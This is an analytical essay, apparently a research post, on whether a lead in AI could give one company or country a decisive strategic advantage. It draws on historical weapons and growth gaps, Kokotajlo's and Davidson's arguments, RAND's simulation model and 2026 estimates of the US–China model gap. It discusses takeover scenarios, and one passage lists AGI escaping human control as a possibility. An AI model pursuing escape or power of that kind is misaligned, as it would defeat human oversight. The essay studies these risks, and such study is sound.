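At market exchange rates, by contrast, MDWiki puts China's share of the world economy at 1.6% in 1987. It is now about 17%, still well below the American share. The yuan's fall during the 1980s made the low point look lower than it was. Income per head has risen from around a twentieth of the American level in 1978 to between a quarter and a third now.

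These are the main growth gaps since 1750:

| Who grew faster, and measure | Period | Growth gap (points a year) | Years to double the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain over China, manufacturing | 1750–1800 | 1.6 | 43 |
| Britain over China, manufacturing | 1800–1860 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Britain over China, total output | 1820–1870 | 2.4 | 29 |
| Germany over Britain, total output | 1870–1913 | 0.9 | 76 |
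| United States over Britain, total output | 1870–1913 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Japan over Britain, GDP per head | 1870–1913 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Japan over United States, GDP per head | 1950–1973 | 5.3 | 13 |
| China over United States, total output | 1978–2003 | 4.7–6.3 | 11–15 |

The gaps that changed fastest in the table involved followers, which could copy technology the leader had to invent. By 1950 Japan had eighty years' worth of electrical, chemical and mechanical technology to adopt, and its growth slowed in the 1970s as it approached the American level.

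Most poor countries, however, did not grow this way. Bénétrix and his co-authors find that less industrialised countries tended to raise manufacturing output per person faster than industrialised ones only between 1920 and 1990, and most strongly from 1950 to 1973. Britain's lead in machinery over Germany and the United States eroded, and *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on rivalry over AI, uses Britain's machinery as an example of its claim that commanding technological leads have always eroded. But Mali's income per head fell from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. Mali's growth lagged Britain's by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year for more than two centuries, under both colonial rule and independence, although Britain had no law against exporting machinery after 1843.

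## Does faster technical progress make a short lead decisive?

Britain was about 67 years ahead of Germany in manufacturing output per person in 1860 and 47 years ahead in 1900, but it was never able to conquer Germany. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a much shorter lead could be enough if AI speeds up technical progress. He was answering people who expected AI progress to be continuous and spread among many projects, like the industrial revolution, and concluded that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo accepted their premise, in the form of Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project or AI system would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

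### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had an advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier equivalent to 400 chess rating points. A player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and newer steamships were obsolete a decade or so later. Fighter aircraft could keep shooting down aircraft thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. He infers that a state thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.

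If progress runs 10 times as fast, three years should bring as much change as thirty years did before. At 100 times the speed, the same change should take less than four months.

People often told him that no project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied that a project can use every idea others publish as well as its own secret ones. If the rest of the world publishes 100 ideas a year and the leader finds 12 more and keeps them secret, the leader has 112 new ideas a year and everyone else has at most 100 plus their own secrets. The leader can therefore stay ahead while producing only a small part of the world's innovations.

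The leader also has to keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they depend on people and institutions that would not have changed much. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain's bans on exporting machines and on the emigration of skilled workers had failed, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a laboratory does. He also expected investors to be patient, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year.

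### How long did leads in weapons last?

A new weapon could make older ones nearly useless. On 8 March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon. But the Union's ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night and fought the *Virginia* to a draw the next day.

Leads between great powers usually lasted longer than a day, but rarely anything like thirty years:

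| Weapon | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagoing ironclad, launch | France, 1859 | Britain, 1860 | 1 year |
| Dreadnought battleship, launch | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1908 | 2 years |
| Tank, first use in battle | Britain, 1916 | France, 1917 | 7 months |
| Atomic bomb, test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, test | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
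| Intercontinental missile, long-range test | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 year |
| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

HMS *Dreadnought* outclassed every battleship afloat, so it made Britain's own battleship fleet, the largest in the world, obsolete. Germany could then start the race again from a better position. By 1914 it had about two dreadnoughts for every three of Britain's. One of Kokotajlo's commenters thought this was typical of the battleship era, when every state with enough shipyards switched to the new design and the advantage went to whoever could build most.

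The American lead in stealth aircraft exceeded Kokotajlo's thirty-year mark, but Russia and China both had nuclear weapons, so the lead did not make it possible to conquer them. A lead in one weapon is decisive only if the other side has no other adequate defence. Kokotajlo imagined a state thirty years ahead in everything, and no great power of the industrial era had such a lead over all its rivals.

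The American monopoly on atomic bombs is the closest case. A state can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it, so American restraint does not count against Kokotajlo's argument. The small arsenal does, since the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. The Soviet bomb is also ambiguous evidence about spying. The Soviet Union began its full-scale effort only after Hiroshima, and its first bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. It spent much of the remaining time mining uranium and building reactors, which it had to do even with stolen documents.

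Defeating an army with older weapons is also easier than controlling a country. A commenter likened the American advantage in Afghanistan in 2001 to a thirty-year lead in weapons. The Taliban lost power within about two months, but they took it back in 2021. The same commenter doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910, as Kokotajlo had supposed, because that world produced too little fuel and steel to supply the German army. Kokotajlo thought that Germany would have overrun western Europe first, but he conceded that the objection might be right.

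### What is three years worth?

If a follower is on the same growth path as the leader but L years behind, the ratio between their outputs is e^(gL), where g is the growth rate:

| Growth rate | Lead of 0.3 years | Lead of 3 years | Lead of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 2.5 | 8,100 |
| 300% | 2.5 | 8,100 | about 10^39 |

A three-year lead is barely noticeable when economies grow at 3% a year, but at 300% it makes the leader's output about 8,100 times the follower's. These are continuous rates, so 300% means that output multiplies about twentyfold every year. If it instead meant that output quadrupled each year, the ratio would still be 64.

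Kokotajlo's three examples are leads of 30 years at 3% growth, three years at 30% and 0.3 years at 300%, and each gives the leader about 2.5 times the follower's output. That is not enough to conquer the world. The American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's in 1913, but the United States could not have conquered Britain's empire and everyone else. So his argument has to rest on better weapons and other technology, not on greater output. It also assumes that everything speeds up together. If research went 100 times as fast but shipyards and factories did not, a four-month lead might end before the leader had built many of its new weapons.

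### Two cars on a ramp

Within months, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in his argument. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were measured in years.

Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that it has kept secret from its closest rival, and both regions gain 100 ideas a year. The rival is three years behind. If both then start gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the rival can make up 300 ideas in less than four months, even if the leader keeps them all secret. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to be three years ahead again.

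Kokotajlo explained this with two identical cars that drive up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same would happen to two AI projects that kept all their ideas secret. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically because both are soon going much faster. The wind stands for public ideas, and the engines stand for the 10% of ideas that each project discovers and keeps to itself.

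A simple model puts numbers on this. Assume that each project's progress is proportional to the ideas it can use, and that a share p of that progress comes from its own secrets. If general progress speeds up by a factor S, the leader's surplus of ideas grows by a factor of S^p, and its lead in years shrinks by a factor of S^(1−p). For a lead that starts at three years:

| Share of progress from a project's own secrets | Lead after a 10-fold speed-up | Lead after a 100-fold speed-up |
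|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 17 days |
| 0% | 3.6 months | 11 days |
| Lead needed, by Kokotajlo's rule | 3 years | 3.6 months |

If projects share everything, faster progress doesn't make a lead more decisive. Each month of lead represents more progress, but the lead shrinks to proportionally fewer months, so the leader always has a tenth of what it needs for a decisive advantage. If 90% of ideas are public, it has only 16% of what it needs even when progress is 100 times faster. At that speed, a three-year lead becomes decisive only if at least half of progress comes from secret work.

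The model assumes that the rival does secret work on the same scale. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead. That is more plausible if no rival has comparable secrets, because everyone else would then have only the other 70%. He also stood by his claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

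### Could a company do it, or only a state?

Christiano had objected for different reasons. He thought that AI progress came mainly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less from a few brilliant people sharing insights. Companies also routinely use one another's secret innovations by buying products that contain them. A company that refused to sell its technology would have less money for computers and fall behind competitors that sold theirs. To own more computing power than everyone else, it would need a large share of world spending, and Christiano thought that at that size it would be more like a coalition of states than a project.

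He did think a major power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as growth accelerated. A company could do it while still small only if investors overlooked an extraordinarily valuable opportunity, which he called a gigantic market failure.

Kokotajlo at first replied that investors or a wealthy parent company could support a secretive project for a few years. He then accepted that in a very fast-growing economy, whoever could afford the project one year might be poor by comparison the next. He suggested instead that a government could tax the whole AI industry to fund its own secret project. This version of his argument seems much stronger, though it is close to what Christiano had already granted.

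Another commenter pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from large states. A project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would need roughly seventeen doublings to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller groups need longer leads, but said that income was a poor guide to who could take over, citing Cortés. That example shifts the argument from technical leads to politics, because the conquistadors had allies and could exploit their enemies' weaknesses.

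They also disagreed about coalitions. The second- to tenth-placed projects could pool their work against the leader, but Kokotajlo thought a large coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries secret, because more people could leak or sell them. Christiano asked why the leader could spy on everyone else while nobody could spy on the leader. A third participant thought even a rival who stole the leader's software might need longer than 0.3 years to learn to use it well, though another replied that learning would probably speed up too.

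### How far ahead are the leading AI developers?

Several organisations now estimate the leads that Kokotajlo had to guess. Most compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this comparison overlaps with one between China and the United States.

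Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. In May 2026 it estimated, for each day of that year, how much time had passed since the best closed model was last no better, within the margin of error, than the best open-weight model available that day. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested hacking skills. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) adapted Epoch AI's method to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

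| Estimate by | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
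| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Much of the variation comes from definitions. Epoch AI's four-month lag becomes six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, its model was about as good as American ones released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can train for tests they know in advance, so the non-public ones are probably a better guide. However, The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and reports that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, whereas CAISI's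 show a widening one.

Some reports find hardly any gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for the American lead in March as 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found the gap in test scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in the autumn, when DeepSeek's best score on one set of tests was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. But a small gap in scores can still mean a long gap in time. Scores on most tests cannot exceed 100, so they bunch together near the top, and a gap of two or three points may take many months to close.

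Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports more recent estimates. In September, Firefox maker Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lagged by three to six months. Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article warns that the gap could reach nine months, partly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad.

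The other reason is that American developers are trying to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation weakens one defence of Kokotajlo's original argument, a commenter's suggestion that a leader could sell the use of its AI without revealing the technology, as Google does with its search engine. Customers who buy enough answers can sometimes use them to copy part of the AI's ability, so sales can spread the technology.

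AI's ability to write software is growing fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead has AI that can complete tasks twice as long as its followers' AI can, and a leader eight months ahead has AI that can complete tasks four times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month while followers still took four months to catch up, the leader's tasks would be sixteen times as long.

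On this measure, AI is improving about 37 times as fast as artificial light became cheaper between 1800 and 1992, when the work needed to buy it halved about every twelve years. An eight-month lead in AI would then contain as much progress as about 25 years in lighting, close to Kokotajlo's thirty. But lighting is only one industrial technology, chosen here because its progress is easy to measure, and the ability to complete long programming tasks isn't the same as military power. For a four-month lead to equal thirty years of general industrial progress, AI would have to make technology as a whole advance 90 times as fast. Kokotajlo imagined a leader whose advantage narrowed to six months midway through the transition and compared this to 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution, but his own range of speeds implies 5 to 50 years.

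Most published estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Kokotajlo's argument depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. The two lags differ if the leader and follower improve at different rates. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and by scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match it around March 2027. That 11-month lag is roughly twice the backward-looking lag, although the plausible range is about 9 to 14 months.

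When an American company leads, however, its closest rival is usually another American company. In Epoch AI's data for the spring of 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, less than the margin of error on some of the scores. Kokotajlo's scenario requires one project to be well ahead of the next best, and there is no such lead in these figures.

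Comparisons of public models leave out any models that companies have kept to themselves. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026, partly because of legal uncertainty. Kokotajlo had expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff. If they did, estimates based on released models would miss the lead just as it became important.

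## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world with AI?

Kokotajlo's argument relied on better weapons and other technology, because a lead of a few years gives only a modest advantage in output. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether a large advantage in output could be enough. The country that led in AI might grow until every other economy was negligible by comparison, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

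Today a country cannot use its growing wealth to produce more adult workers. If AGI could do physical as well as mental work, a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. Davidson thinks growth would then become hyperbolic. If countries neither traded nor copied one another, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of world output. For this to happen, output would at some point have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks technology could in time allow output to double within weeks.

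### Why the leader would need half of world output

Countries do trade, and trading partners grow together as a bloc. If the United States had 25% of world output and the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with one another, the rest of the world would grow three times as fast as the United States under the hyperbolic formula. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

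A bare majority would not help much, though. Under the formula, the reciprocal of each economy's size (1 divided by its output) falls by the same amount every year, so the difference between two blocs' reciprocals never changes. That makes it possible to work out how much world output must grow before the leader has 99% of it:

| Leader's starting share | Growth in world output before the leader reaches 99% |
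|---|---|
| 51% | 1,240-fold |
| 60% | 119-fold |
| 70% | 52-fold |
| 80% | 26-fold |

At today's energy use per unit of output, an economy 1,240 times as large as the present one would need about a seventh of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country that had just passed half of world output would probably run into physical limits, or lose its lead as others copied it, long before it became as dominant as the formula predicts.

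Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could form such a bloc now. A rival bloc would be harder to form, since China, India and Europe would all have to cooperate. Europe may not have much to contribute in AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Negele, Juijn and colleagues worry that the European Union will have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and falling behind economically.

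### Is Britain's rise a guide?

Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output by itself, since a rise like Britain's would bring its share to about 70%. A rise like Britain's over the shorter period from 1700 to 1870 would bring the US share to only 53%.

Speed is a bigger problem for the comparison with Britain. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's output grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's, which would take about 150 years at Britain's pace. Doing it in twenty years would require a growth gap of 5.5 points a year. China has outgrown the United States by about that much since 1978, but China could copy existing technology.

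Britain also started much smaller. It produced 2.9% of world output in 1700, so the rest of the world was a market more than thirty times its size. For much of the nineteenth century it sold more than half of its cotton goods abroad, and it imported raw cotton and food that its own land could not supply. A country with 70% of world output would have a foreign market less than half its own size, so it would have to sell most of its extra production at home.

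The United States is a better example of a technological leader that was already large. By Maddison's estimates, it produced about 27% of world output in 1950, when Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war. By 1998 its share had fallen to about 22%, mostly because other countries were catching up.

Britain's rise supports Davidson in one respect. Much of the growth in British output came from having more people. AI workers could play the same part, and a country could probably add them much faster than Britain added people.

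### Suppliers, copying and precedent

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States would have to rediscover decades of ASML's work to replace them. Davidson imagines that a leading country with more than half of world output stops trading, and every economy loses two thirds of its output. The leader still has more than half of what remains, and if its output doubles every year, it makes up the loss in about nineteen months. It might never have to stop trading, because the threat might be enough to make other countries accept a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

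This works only if everyone loses about the same share of output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the other countries, which can still trade with one another, lose half of theirs. Each side then has 20% of the original world output, so the leader no longer has a majority.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better if it spends longer reasoning, it published a graph of performance against computing time. He thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy a robot or a phone and take it apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, lowering American output in order to raise the country's share of world output.

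Davidson also expects AGI to make other countries' factories more valuable, because AI that can only think needs workers and machines to make things, and most of the world's are outside the United States. He imagines American AI teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. If several American AI companies competed for German customers, German firms might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany. American companies might instead buy the foreign factories, or tell their AI systems not to help customers copy the technology. Davidson leaves open which would happen.

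The United States accounts for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and current American policy partly encourages the spread of AI to other countries. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports", and the European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. But since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and nearly all Chinese AI models are still trained on American hardware.

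Davidson therefore thinks one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that extends the chip controls to keep AGI from authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try it, using obedient AI systems to run the government.

His last objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of output form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second answer is stronger, because allies in an American-led bloc would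 have to trust the United States not to outgrow them next. It already produces nearly half the bloc's output, and a lead in AI would soon give it more than half.

### Space and a single company

Even a country with 90% of world output might lose its lead once it reached the limits of what technology can do, because its growth would stop and others would catch up. Davidson argues that it could make the lead permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy while it was ahead, since only about a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth.

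Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The world's total is worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the scenario was more plausible if AI had first improved its own software very rapidly.

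### RAND's model of a lead that grows or fades

In February 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Decisive Economic Advantage*, in which Tobias Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following one. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work that people can. The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much computing hardware they have (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months, after which the gaps change like this:

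dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), with the last term only when z is larger than h

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

y is the gap in income per head, which depends on the other gaps and on how quickly investment responds to them. The three λ terms set how a gap affects its own growth. When λ is negative, copying closes the gap, and at −0.14 half of it disappears in about five years. β measures how much AI improves through use, ρ how strongly better AI encourages wider use, τ how much a hardware shortage holds back use, and μ how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

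If both λx and λz are negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead fades when λx·λz is larger than β·ρ and grows when it is smaller. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that copying would halve each gap in about three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades, but if both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows. A shortage of hardware slows the leader, though its lead can still grow if higher income lets it buy hardware quickly enough. If λx is positive, meaning that better AI helps build better AI faster than others can copy it, the lead always grows.

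Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each and drew most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of runs the lead was of the kind that fades. In 28% it was of the kind that grows but stayed below a hundredfold gap in income, and after twenty years the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. In the other 51% the gap reached a hundredfold, which requires a growth gap of about 26 percentage points a year. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

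| Head start | Investment responds | Lead fades | Lead grows, under a hundredfold | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead faded.

The parameter λx accounts for most of the extreme results. It was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma drew λx from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight, or roughly 2,500. Around 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest, so economic dominance would have looked rare if the range had stopped at zero.

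The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from the recent pace of progress in AI software and assumes that automated research would make it four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1.

The model also sets no limit on how large a lead can grow. With λx at 0.5, a 10% lead in AI quality would become more than a millionfold lead within ten years, even without the effects of the other equations. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might still be very large. The catch-up growth of Japan and China suggests that copying often works this way.

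Sytsma compares income per head, so the gap in total output also depends on population. If the two blocs had equal populations, a hundredfold gap in income per head would give the leader 99% of their combined output. If the follower had ten times as many people as the leader, the leader would have 91%.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* also tests what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs in which AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of those in which it was. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented such a gap in only 19% and 1% of these runs, respectively. Restrictions worked better if they began before the gap reached fivefold, but they still prevented a hundredfold gap in only about a quarter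 of the self-reinforcing runs. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income probably could not enforce such restrictions unless it controlled something the leader could not replace, such as ASML's machines.

### What economists expect

The Council of Economic Advisers lists economists' estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, and most are far smaller than Davidson's argument requires. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.9 to 1.6% for the United States over ten years. The highest estimate in which people still have work, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, is 20 to 45%. Information technology raised American GDP by about 14%, according to an older estimate.

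In a study of a possible new Great Divergence, Cristian Alonso and colleagues expect AI to raise American GDP by 4.7 to 19.5% in the long run. The gains are largest if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, which would also widen the gap with poorer countries because more of their workers are unskilled.

These estimates all assume that AI replaces only some human work. The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis but cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines that could do every human task would make the economy grow by 45% a year. A RAND growth model for 2025 to 2045 falls in between, with AI agents adding 3.8 percentage points to growth. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* forecasts that AI will bring growth in the tens of per cent a year, so that the leaders' GDP would "trounce those behind" within a decade.

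The table shows what each estimate would do to the American share of world output if it applied to the United States alone. The last two rows assume that other countries grow by 3% a year, and the 30% for Situational Awareness is an illustration:

| Estimate | American share after ten years (now 25%) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, at most 1.6% more GDP | 25% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, at most 45% more GDP | 33% |
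| RAND, 3.8 points more growth a year | 33% |
| Situational Awareness, growth of 30% a year | 77% |
| Hanson, growth of 45% a year | 91% |

Even the most optimistic estimate for partial automation leaves the United States far short of half of world output, and it would gain less if other countries used AI too. Economists and Davidson therefore disagree mainly about whether and how soon AI will be able to do nearly all work, including physical work, a question that growth calculations cannot settle.

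The Council thinks recent spending already casts doubt on the lowest estimates, since AI-related investment added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because Acemoglu's figure is a forecast of AI's effect over a decade, whereas building data centres raises GDP immediately, even if they never make anyone more productive. The Council also argues for the administration's own policies throughout the paper.

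Physical production may slow growth even if AI becomes very capable. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. An economy that doubled every year would have to double its supply of chips in less time than it now takes to build one factory. Better robots might shorten construction, but existing factories would have to make the first generation of them. In Sytsma's model, hardware shortages delay a self-reinforcing lead but don't reverse it.

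### From output to power

Even a country that produced nearly everything might not be able to dominate the others. North Korea has less than a thousandth of world output, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Situational Awareness argues that fast growth could overcome such a deterrent, because robot factories could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The defences would have to work almost perfectly, since even a few nuclear warheads could destroy several cities.

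In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. A government would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes thinks this could sometimes be unworkable.

Economic growth is only one of five ways in which Stokes expects AGI to affect the balance of power. AGI could also give a country influence over the world's information, provide new weapons, escape human control or upset domestic politics. The last two could weaken the country that developed AGI first. Stokes also doubts that AGI is the main goal of China's AI developers, as it is in Silicon Valley. A country that focused more on using ordinary AI could gain ground on one racing to build AGI, much as Ding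 argues happened with earlier technologies.

Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners could reach the same conclusions about the United States. If American output grew by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%, the United States would still need almost five years to go from a quarter of world output to half. Its rivals could see this in the growth figures and would have good reason to act before it reached half.
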